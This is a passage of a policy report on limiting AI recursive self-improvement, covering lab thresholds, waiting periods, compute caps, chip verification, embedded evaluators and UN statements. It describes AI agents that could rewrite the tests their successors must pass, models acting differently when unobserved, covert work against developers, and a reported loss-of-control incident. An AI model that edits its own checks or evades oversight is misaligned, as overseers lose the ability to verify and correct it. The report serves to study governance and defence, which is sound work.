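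*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level comes too late. At five times the old speed, a developer would make almost three years of progress in seven months before it had to stop. A laboratory that settled at four times the old speed would never reach this second sign. The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generation" of progress or "several months", and that no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although outsiders tested it in every other category OpenAI tracks.

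The essay proposes that developers halt when models have a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person two months, with an independent body running the tests. If the trend in METR's figures since March 2024 continued, models would reach two working months around the middle of 2027. The proposed limit is clearer than OpenAI's, but somebody would first have to build the tests, and timing a person on each task would take two months.

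OpenAI can also rewrite its thresholds whenever it likes, and it decides whether a revision makes the rules stricter or looser. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, after Astra came close to the critical level for hacking.

According to the same critique of OpenAI, Anthropic's threshold was a twofold speed-up, which the laboratory would have reached. It is less clear what the laboratory would then have to do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell short. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that pledge, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The policy now relies mainly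 on published safety plans and risk reports. If the laboratory had the same policy and a rival close behind, it could continue development after reporting the risk.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. At both levels, the framework calls for stricter security and a review of the company's safety case, including before large-scale internal use. The laboratory would reach the lower level if a doubling counts as substantial. Someone would then at least have to write down why the agents are safe, though the company itself would judge the explanation.

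Applying a threshold based on speed also requires deciding what caused the speed-up. Suppose the laboratory became twice as fast, but more chips alone would have made it 1.4 times as fast. AI would then account for the remaining factor of about 1.4, and the laboratory could argue that it was well below a twofold limit on AI's contribution. Whoever chooses the method of calculation can therefore decide whether the laboratory has exceeded the limit.

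### A common threshold that outsiders check

On 24 September 2026, AI Safety Connect and two other campaign groups, CeSIA and The Future Society, published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). It asks governments to take this choice away from the companies and limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to use the companies' limits as the basis for a "common, independently verified threshold".

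An independent authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems, including those they use only internally, meet safety requirements. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings. This would change the laboratory much more than any company threshold would, because an auditor could ask the manager why she approved a particular run and would find that she can't explain it.

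The signatories leave the threshold to governments, so it is still undecided whether the laboratory would have to stop. It would have to under a twofold threshold but not under a fivefold one. Governments that start from the companies' limits will find both figures there, and the companies and states with the most to lose from a strict limit will argue for the looser one.

Other requests are even less specific. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) asks countries to press for a limit until the research to make self-improvement safe "has been done", repeating a request by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of AI. "Limit the use" could mean a complete stop or a small reduction, and neither his piece nor the September statement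 defines recursive self-improvement.

OpenAI also wants common measures, but with weaker consequences. In September 2026 it proposed international standards with shared measures of progress towards self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI said it did not intend them as a system of licences, compulsory tests before release or approval of models. After a review, a laboratory could carry on unless its government had decided otherwise.

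Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI opposes "fully autonomous RSI" (recursive self-improvement), which the company wrote "we should not pursue" until it can be done safely. This position does not cover the laboratory, which is not "fully" autonomous because a manager signs off.

OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI can surpass human abilities, and that developers show their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

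OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of the measures. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of pieces in the text and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If it gave each correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. A model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

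Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and a developer would find it hard to dispute the result. But companies divide text into pieces in different ways, so they would have to correct for this. They would also have to use the same test texts, which no model had seen in training. More importantly, a model's perplexity doesn't change when engineers give it better tools or let a thousand copies of it work together. The invented laboratory's agents could therefore become much more productive without approaching the threshold. OpenAI proposes to use other tests as well, and the limit would depend heavily on them.

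Still, the demand for reliable monitoring comes close to addressing the problem at the laboratory. The laboratory fails if monitoring requires that people be able to understand what the agents are doing, but it might pass if a second AI system watching the agents is enough, even though the manager would be no better informed.

### A limit on pace

A pace limit allows self-improvement but slows it. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, leading figures from AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Clark, who reproduced the text, lists chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. They warned that AI's capabilities could grow too fast for people to understand or control, and asked for the option to slow development. They didn't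 ask anyone to use that option yet, so the letter would change nothing at the laboratory.

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, called for slower development. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate. In a second essay, on 30 November, he said Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

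The table shows the most such a rule could slow a developer down, which would happen if work on the next model stopped completely during the wait.

| Days between models with no waiting period | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 194 | 240 | 270 |
| 30 | 44 | 90 | 120 |
| 5 | 19 | 65 | 95 |

A 14-day wait would barely slow the invented laboratory, which produces a model about every 180 days. It would still progress nearly 1.9 times as fast as before it used agents, compared with about 1.5 times under a 60-day wait and a little over 1.3 times under a 90-day wait. The same 14-day wait would have much more effect on a laboratory that could otherwise produce a model every five days, which would then need almost four times as long for each one.

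The slowdown would be smaller, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait. But no new model could help with its successor until the wait was over. Ten rounds of improvement, each using the newest model, would take at least 140 days with a 14-day wait and about two and a half years with a 90-day wait. The wait would therefore be a significant obstacle to an intelligence explosion, even though it slows ordinary research in 2026 only a little.

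A waiting period gives the laboratory time for tests, though it doesn't make the manager any better at judging a training run. If a proper evaluation of a new model takes two months, a 14-day wait is too short, but a wait of 60 to 90 days allows the laboratory to finish the evaluation before the model starts working on a successor.

The rule also needs a definition of a "new frontier model". A laboratory might update its agents a little every week and claim that no single update is a new model. A limit on total improvement since the last complete evaluation would be harder to avoid, but it would require an agreed measure of improvement, and capability thresholds have the same difficulty.

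Anthropic's 14 days are less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei recommends. Competition is a likely reason, as it was when the company dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. According to Anews, it then cited the disadvantage of falling behind its rivals as a reason for common standards. A company that adopts a limit alone will probably make it only as strict as competition allows.

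### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that substantially outperforms humans in essentially every intellectual domain. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

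The laboratory doesn't have a superintelligent system, so it seems to comply, but whether it is "developing" one could depend on what its managers say they are building. The same experiments could be illegal if the stated aim is superintelligence and legal if it is a better coding assistant. An inspector would have to judge the managers' intentions or draw an earlier line that doesn't depend on them, which a limit on self-improvement could provide.

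Another reason to set the limit earlier is that a company might discover only after building a model that the model is superintelligent. By then the company would already have broken the prohibition, and might no longer be able to do anything about it.

A prohibition on superintelligence, on the other hand, would also cover a system that human researchers built without help from AI agents. Building it that way would satisfy every rule about self-improvement, but the system could still be impossible to control.

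The conditions for lifting the prohibition are as vague as its scope. Nobody has established who would measure the scientific consensus, what majority would be enough, or whether the public of one country could decide for the rest. OpenAI's November proposal would instead let developers go further once they had shown that their safeguards were adequate, without requiring strong public support at each step.

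### Where do research tools end and forbidden self-improvement begin?

All of these limits except the prohibition on superintelligence must distinguish tools that help researchers from the self-improvement they restrict, and there may be no obvious place to draw that line. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes self-improvement as the result of many gains that build on one another, in the models, their tools and the software that coordinates them. It adds that there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

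The share of work that agents do can be a misleading measure. Suppose a laboratory's staff run 100 experiments a month, and agents then add 900 small ones that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. The agents now run 90 per cent of the experiments, though people still run their original 100. If a rule set the maximum at 80 per cent, the laboratory could also comply by having people start more of the experiments by hand.

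Looking at individual tasks is more useful. The table describes four things that the laboratory's agents might do.

| Task | Does it help produce the next model sooner? | Does a person approve it? | Does the agent decide what counts as better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart crashed training jobs | Yes | No | No |
| Make training code faster, with fixed tests | Yes | No | No |
| Choose which experiments to run | Yes | No | Partly |
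| Rewrite the tests that the next model must pass | Possibly | Yes, the manager signs | Yes |

A rule against anything that speeds up the next model would forbid the first three tasks, including repairs that nobody considers dangerous. It would also forbid much older automation, such as the programs that help engineers design faster chips. An approval rule would forbid the same three tasks but allow the fourth, because the manager signs it. Yet the fourth is the most dangerous for human control, since an agent that rewrites the tests could let a flawed successor pass.

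Chen and colleagues' question, whether the standard of success stays fixed and outside the system, is a better basis for a limit. A drafter could turn it into a rule that no AI system may set or change the tests a developer uses to decide whether to train or release that system's successor. The rule would allow the first two tasks and forbid the fourth. An auditor could check who had permission to edit the tests and who had edited them, which is much easier than estimating how much AI has accelerated research.

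This rule has gaps too. The agents can influence the direction of research by choosing the experiments, without changing any test. Many important qualities of a model, such as whether it behaves the same way when nobody is watching, have no reliable test for the rule to protect. And as long as people write all the tests, the laboratory could do research twenty times as fast without breaking the rule. The rule would therefore work best together with a limit on pace, which would give people time to write new tests when models start to do things the old ones don't cover.

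Drafters also have to decide whether they would rather make the rule too broad or too narrow. A broad rule covers harmless tools and is easy to resent, while a narrow one lets developers do nearly what it forbids under another name. Some unnecessary restrictions are acceptable for a system that people might not be able to switch off, but not for spam filters, which is a good reason to confine the rule to frontier AI.

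### Would a limit stop safety research and medicine?

Critics warn that a limit would block needed research. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from June 2026, describes a split between people who want drastic measures against self-improvement and others who think unrealistic fears will undermine the good AI can do. According to InfoCom, OpenAI expects automated research to help with alignment and with defending critical infrastructure.

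The objection is strongest for safety research. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 was improving its successor when it prepared training data for a more capable model. A rule against AI working on the next model would forbid this. The Beijing rule would permit it with human approval. Amodei's waiting period would also permit it, because the wait applies only to work that improves the capabilities of future models.

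But an exemption for safety gives the laboratory an incentive to relabel capability research as safety research. The two are hard to separate, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant, and faster training code helps safety and capability experiments equally. One partial solution is to let agents do safety research freely on small models but require outside permission for work on a frontier model. Most of the experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner would not need permission, since their agents worked on small models. The last step, testing whether a method that works on a small model also works on a large one, would be slower because it would require permission.

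A limit on pace may help safety research by freeing people who would otherwise be working on the next model. For example, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how serious the issues were.

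Medicine is easier to protect, because a limit on using AI to build better AI doesn't forbid using AI to design a drug or read a scan. Hospitals and drug companies could keep the models they already have, but better models would arrive later. With a 90-day wait, each new generation might come up to 90 days later, and after four generations the delay could add up to almost a year. That delay would harm some patients if the later models would have led to better treatments.

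A prohibition on superintelligence could harm patients more than a waiting period would, since it has no end date. Aguirre accepts this harm because he thinks most of the benefits can wait. Supporters of a waiting period have less to justify, but they too should say how much delay they would accept and how they would check that laboratories used the time to make their models safer.

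## Could outsiders check that a limit is kept?

Outsiders could probably catch a developer that secretly trained a model on the scale of today's largest. They would find it much harder to tell whether AI agents had taken over a laboratory's research. Verification therefore works best for limits on computing power, which restrict self-improvement only indirectly.

### What an inspector would have to observe

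To check a cap on training compute, an inspector needs to know how many AI chips a developer has, where they are and how long the developer used them on one model. To check a waiting period before internal deployment, like the one Amodei proposed, the inspector needs to know when the developer finished a model and whether anyone used it to develop the next one before the period ended. To check a limit on the agents' part in research, the inspector needs to know whether people or agents chose the experiments, wrote the code and edited the tests.

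Some of this is much easier for outsiders to see than the rest. Chips are physical objects that come from a few factories and use a lot of power. A training run leaves files, and internal deployment leaves entries in the company's access logs. Only records of the work and the staff's memories show how much of the research the agents did. Outsiders couldn't distinguish the invented laboratory whose manager approves training runs she can't judge from one whose manager understands every run.

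### Registering and locating chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed an early way to check large training runs through the hardware. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records that explain the snapshots. Governments would also monitor the chip supply to stop anyone from collecting a large number of untracked chips. The rest of the scheme depends on this monitoring, because inspectors can't examine chips they don't know about.

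Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went further and drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. They call the numbers in their draft best guesses.

Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to bring its clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction.

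New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. China's emerging chip industry is a partial exception.

Finding the chips already in use is harder. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists sources that could help, including infrared satellite images, suppliers' documents and social media posts about construction sites. Inspectors could also check the design of a declared data centre for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors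 do at nuclear sites.

A government that wanted to cheat could leave a site off its register. It could also spread 160 chips among ten buildings so that no group exceeds the limit. The draft forbids this, but someone would still have to detect the violation.

### Monitoring data centres and training records

A register doesn't show what the chips are being used for. Under Article VII, inspectors could watch declared data centres continuously, using cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they were running, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to check the declaration.

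Much of the checking is ordinary security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that existing fences and cameras would probably be enough to stop anyone from secretly moving chips in or out of a data centre, provided both sides can monitor the fences and cameras. Working out what the chips are doing is harder, especially where a data centre mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

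Inspectors could also make some uses physically impractical. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. A data centre with slow cables could therefore keep running an existing chatbot but could not easily train a new one.

This would not stop existing agents from doing research, because an agent that designs experiments is a model that has already been trained. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. They thought this mattered less because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance such research substantially. That assumption has become less plausible, since a year later Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its AI research and development.

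Training records can help inspectors detect hidden training runs. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector retrieves a snapshot from a chip and asks the developer to show which training run produced it. A developer that had hidden a large run would need a convincing false history for the snapshot. Shavit identifies making training histories hard to fake as a technical problem for further research. Even a perfect record of a training run would not show whether the idea for the run came from a person or an agent.

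### The compute caps in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the MIRI draft sets three thresholds. The table shows how long it would take to reach each one if every chip performed 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum speed in a common number format.

| Training compute | What the draft requires above this level | 16 chips | 100 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
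| 10^22 FLOP | Report and approval before training starts | 18 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | No further training of an existing model | 6 months | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training at all | 5 years | 289 days | 29 days |

At 4×10^17 operations a second, 1,000 chips need 29 days to reach 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues assume a faster number format and better use of the chips, and calculate that 16 chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. On either set of figures, an unregistered cluster of legal size could reach the lowest threshold fairly soon but would take years to reach the highest.

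The highest threshold is low enough that nobody could legally train DeepSeek-V3 again from scratch. That Chinese model, released in December 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to hand over or show all its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors could pause the run if the model began showing worrying abilities. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

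The draft's definitions of a training run and of the limit for each run leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model count together. If they don't, a developer could improve a model in many steps just below 10^22 without reporting any of them. Governments would have to close this gap before relying on the caps.

### Small experiments and large training runs

A frontier developer using 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI cap, would need 100,000 chips for 29 days, and a site that size is hard to hide. A run that barely exceeds the cap would need 1,000 chips for the same time, and Scher and colleagues aren't sure that anyone would find those.

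Outsiders could hardly detect small experiments. In the alignment study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, each training attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip. At the speed assumed in the table, that is about 7×10^17 FLOP, or one fourteen-thousandth of the draft's reporting threshold. All 1,601 attempts together would still fall well below it. Sixteen unregistered chips could run about 280,000 such experiments in a year without needing a special building or using enough power to attract much attention.

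Registering chips doesn't solve this problem either. A declared data centre with 10,000 chips could complete about 35 runs a day just below 10^22 FLOP, and Article IV would not require approval for any of them. Laboratories would probably use that capacity, as OpenAI did with most of the chips freed by its restrictions on Astra.

A cap could still slow a self-improvement loop because the agents have to use an idea from a small experiment to train a new model before that model can help with the next round of research. If they can't use more than 10^24 FLOP to train it, they lose the gain from a larger training run. Some methods also work only at large scale, and the agents couldn't legally test those.

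The effect would fade as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after just over four years, a run at the cap would match what had required 100 times as much compute at the start. With the tenfold annual improvement that Cunningham and colleagues also list, this would take two years. It would happen sooner if agents sped up the search for better algorithms.

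The limit on unregistered clusters would have to shrink too. With a threefold improvement each year, about five chips could do the work of the original 16 after one year, and fewer than two could do it after two years. Monitoring would eventually have to cover consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as computing power.

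### Restrictions on research

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

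An international body would sort restricted research into work it must monitor and work governments must prohibit. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. These restrictions go much further than Amodei's waiting period or a rule against agents editing their successors' tests.

The article applies less clearly to better harnesses for existing models. Its listed examples concern training methods and chips, and the draft's definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes prompting and other techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the restrictions should also cover algorithms for running models. A regulator could perhaps use the article's general wording to restrict a harness that made research agents much more effective, but the developer would have grounds to disagree.

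Article IX suggests finding illegal research through interviews with researchers, checks on where they work and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could keep track of a group of that size. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

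Tracking researchers also works less well if AI agents do the research. In a laboratory where agents run 90 per cent of the experiments, fewer people need to know about a secret project, so fewer people can reveal it. Inspectors would have to examine the agents' records as well as interview the staff.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see such records, which satellites and power meters can't show. After Amodei and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators in September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, so people can support the letter without expecting an intelligence explosion.

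The letter asks companies to choose evaluators that they don't own, govern or do other significant business with, and to admit several organisations with different expertise. It says evaluators should have full editorial control, subject only to narrow, time-limited redactions. They should be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing their funding if their findings are unflattering. They should also have the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

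The companies were slower to accept these terms than their promises had suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

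On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The architecture exclusion matters for a limit on self-improvement because a research agent might invent a better architecture.

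Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has the lowest of three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Another evaluator, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. This seems to conflict with the letter's condition on other business.

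OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

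These investigations are useful, but they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

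The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual assessors. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but the published terms support much of its complaint.

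For a limit on self-improvement, the bigger problem is that none of the four OpenAI projects aims to measure how much of the company's research is done by agents, or to check whether the company keeps to its own safety rules. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a format that could work here, in which evaluators try to confirm or refute specific claims by the developer. A company could claim, for example, that no agent can change the tests its successor must pass.

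Giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee their independence. The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of good terms. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator may also soften a report in the hope of being invited back. The letter's demand for secure funding wouldn't remove that incentive if companies still chose their evaluators.

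An independent evaluator also cannot always tell what a model will do later. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are hard to apply outside the settings tested. This is less of a problem for checking whether a limit was kept, because the check concerns what the model has already done. For example, an evaluator with a complete log can check whether an agent edited a test last month.

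### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports can reveal breaches that routine checks missed, such as an agent starting a training run without permission. But the company has to notice the incident, recognise what it means and decide to report it. OpenAI missed the significance of its own warning signs in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many incidents a company has left unreported. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The count depends on what the state means by loss of control.

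Employees can fill some of these gaps if they aren't afraid to speak. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also reported that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders.

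The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and cancel any contract terms that stop them from reporting violations. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections help only if someone knows about the violation. Inspectors would still need to check each report, because a whistleblower may misunderstand a project or have a grudge.

For that purpose, the draft provides for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 a year. But the whole Executive Council must agree to each inspection, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft explicitly allows.

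### Secrecy, surveillance and espionage

Companies worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The ban seems reasonable. Constant observation would be more damaging, since staff are unlikely to speak frankly to an evaluator while a colleague listens.

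Governments have the same worry about one another. Under the MIRI draft, developers could show inspectors their code and data on site. The inspectors' access would be logged, and they could not take any data away. Military data centres could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. But Article X requires the international technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. The Chinese government could therefore receive an American company's declarations about its training methods, and the American government could receive a Chinese company's.

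Shavit's approach is meant to avoid this by letting a developer prove that it followed the rules while keeping its models, data and training settings confidential. If it worked, inspectors would need to learn much less. It would not help with a rule about who directs research, because the evidence includes messages, plans and interviews, which are hard to check without reading them.

Surveillance of individuals is harder to defend. Shavit's proposal exempts consumer devices, and few people own 16 H100 chips. But interviewing researchers and tracking where they work affect people who may have done nothing wrong, and an authoritarian government could misuse the information. Scher and colleagues reply that narrow legal powers and international control would reduce this danger, and that a private company with an obedient superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. Only readers who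 already think such a system is likely will find the second argument persuasive.

### What works now and what needs development

Governments could use existing technology to start registering chips and inspecting large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of data centre entrances as highly feasible within two years. Companies can also give evaluators access to their code, logs and staff as soon as they choose to, as Anthropic did about a month after its promise.

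Chips that report their own use would reduce the need for on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions secure against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, although weaker ones might be ready in months. They think engineers could add such mechanisms to existing chips in one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centre or make sure the chips were switched off.

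Other checks need research before anyone could rely on them. Inspectors cannot reliably find small hidden clusters, or tell whether a model running on known chips is answering customers or designing its successor. They also have no agreed way to measure how much of the research the agents do.

A government could make later inspections much easier by requiring developers to keep tamper-resistant logs now. The logs would record when each model was finished, which models worked on its successor, and who changed the tests.

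## What have United Nations bodies said and asked for?

Since 2023, UN bodies and officials have often asked for human control of AI but rarely mentioned self-improvement. The clearest requests to limit self-improvement came from campaigners who timed their statements to UN meetings. None of the steps in the table requires a developer to change how it builds AI.

| UN step | On human control | On self-improvement | Legal effect |
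|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | States promise "robust human oversight" | Nothing | Political commitment |
| General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Human oversight becomes a topic for discussion | Nothing | Creates a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue |
| Volker Türk's speech and letter, September 2026 | Asks for independent checks of autonomous systems | A request for a limit, according to Brakel | Appeal by a UN official |
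| Security Council meeting, 23 September 2026 | Sam Altman and Russia ask for it, in different forms | Dario Amodei warns that capabilities could accelerate beyond control | No decision |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November 2026 | Participants support an initiative on human control of frontier AI | No reported request for a limit | Political appeal |

### The Security Council's first meetings on AI

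The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under the United Kingdom's presidency. China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China's warning concerns losing control of AI, while the United States' warning can apply even when a government fully controls the system.

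Several of the later meetings were also about how people use AI. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists an informal meeting in December 2023 and a second formal meeting in December 2024, during the United States' presidency of the Council. At the informal meeting, Albania and the United Arab Emirates brought up hate speech and disinformation.

South Korea then convened a high-level debate in September 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres warned that "the window is closing to shape AI", as UN News' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025) reports. Pakistan's defence minister wanted to prohibit applications "without meaningful human control", in a speech that APP's *Pakistan pushes for UN oversight of AI* (2025) describes as mainly about military uses. So in 2025 the phrase still meant roughly what Article 36 had meant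 by it in the debate on weapons.

### The compact, the panel and the dialogue

The General Assembly took up civilian AI separately. Guterres had appointed a group of experts, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which finished its work in September 2024. In their final report, the experts wrote that nobody understood AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict how it would evolve. They added that people are not held accountable for deciding to deploy systems they don't understand. On this view, human control was already incomplete in 2024, before AI agents did much research, and self-improvement would make the problem worse.

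In the same month, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a declaration on digital technology in which they committed to promoting "robust human oversight" of AI. The Compact doesn't define "robust", so a government could claim to meet its wording with an engineer who approves 300 code changes a day without reading them. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists what an overseer must be able to do, such as override an output or stop the system.

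The advisory body had also proposed an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who do not represent their governments. Their task is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and to publish a yearly summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore report how much AI research is now done by AI systems, or how well people can supervise it, but it has no mandate to recommend a limit, although its members can recommend one in their own names.

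The resolution covers only non-military AI. It would not cover a state's use of AI agents to develop better military models, even if civilian laboratories used the same agents.

The second new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Human oversight is one of its set topics, along with safety, human rights and the gap in AI capacity between countries. The Dialogue cannot make rules, though states may agree there on what they later put into law.

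### The panel's first report and the Geneva Dialogue

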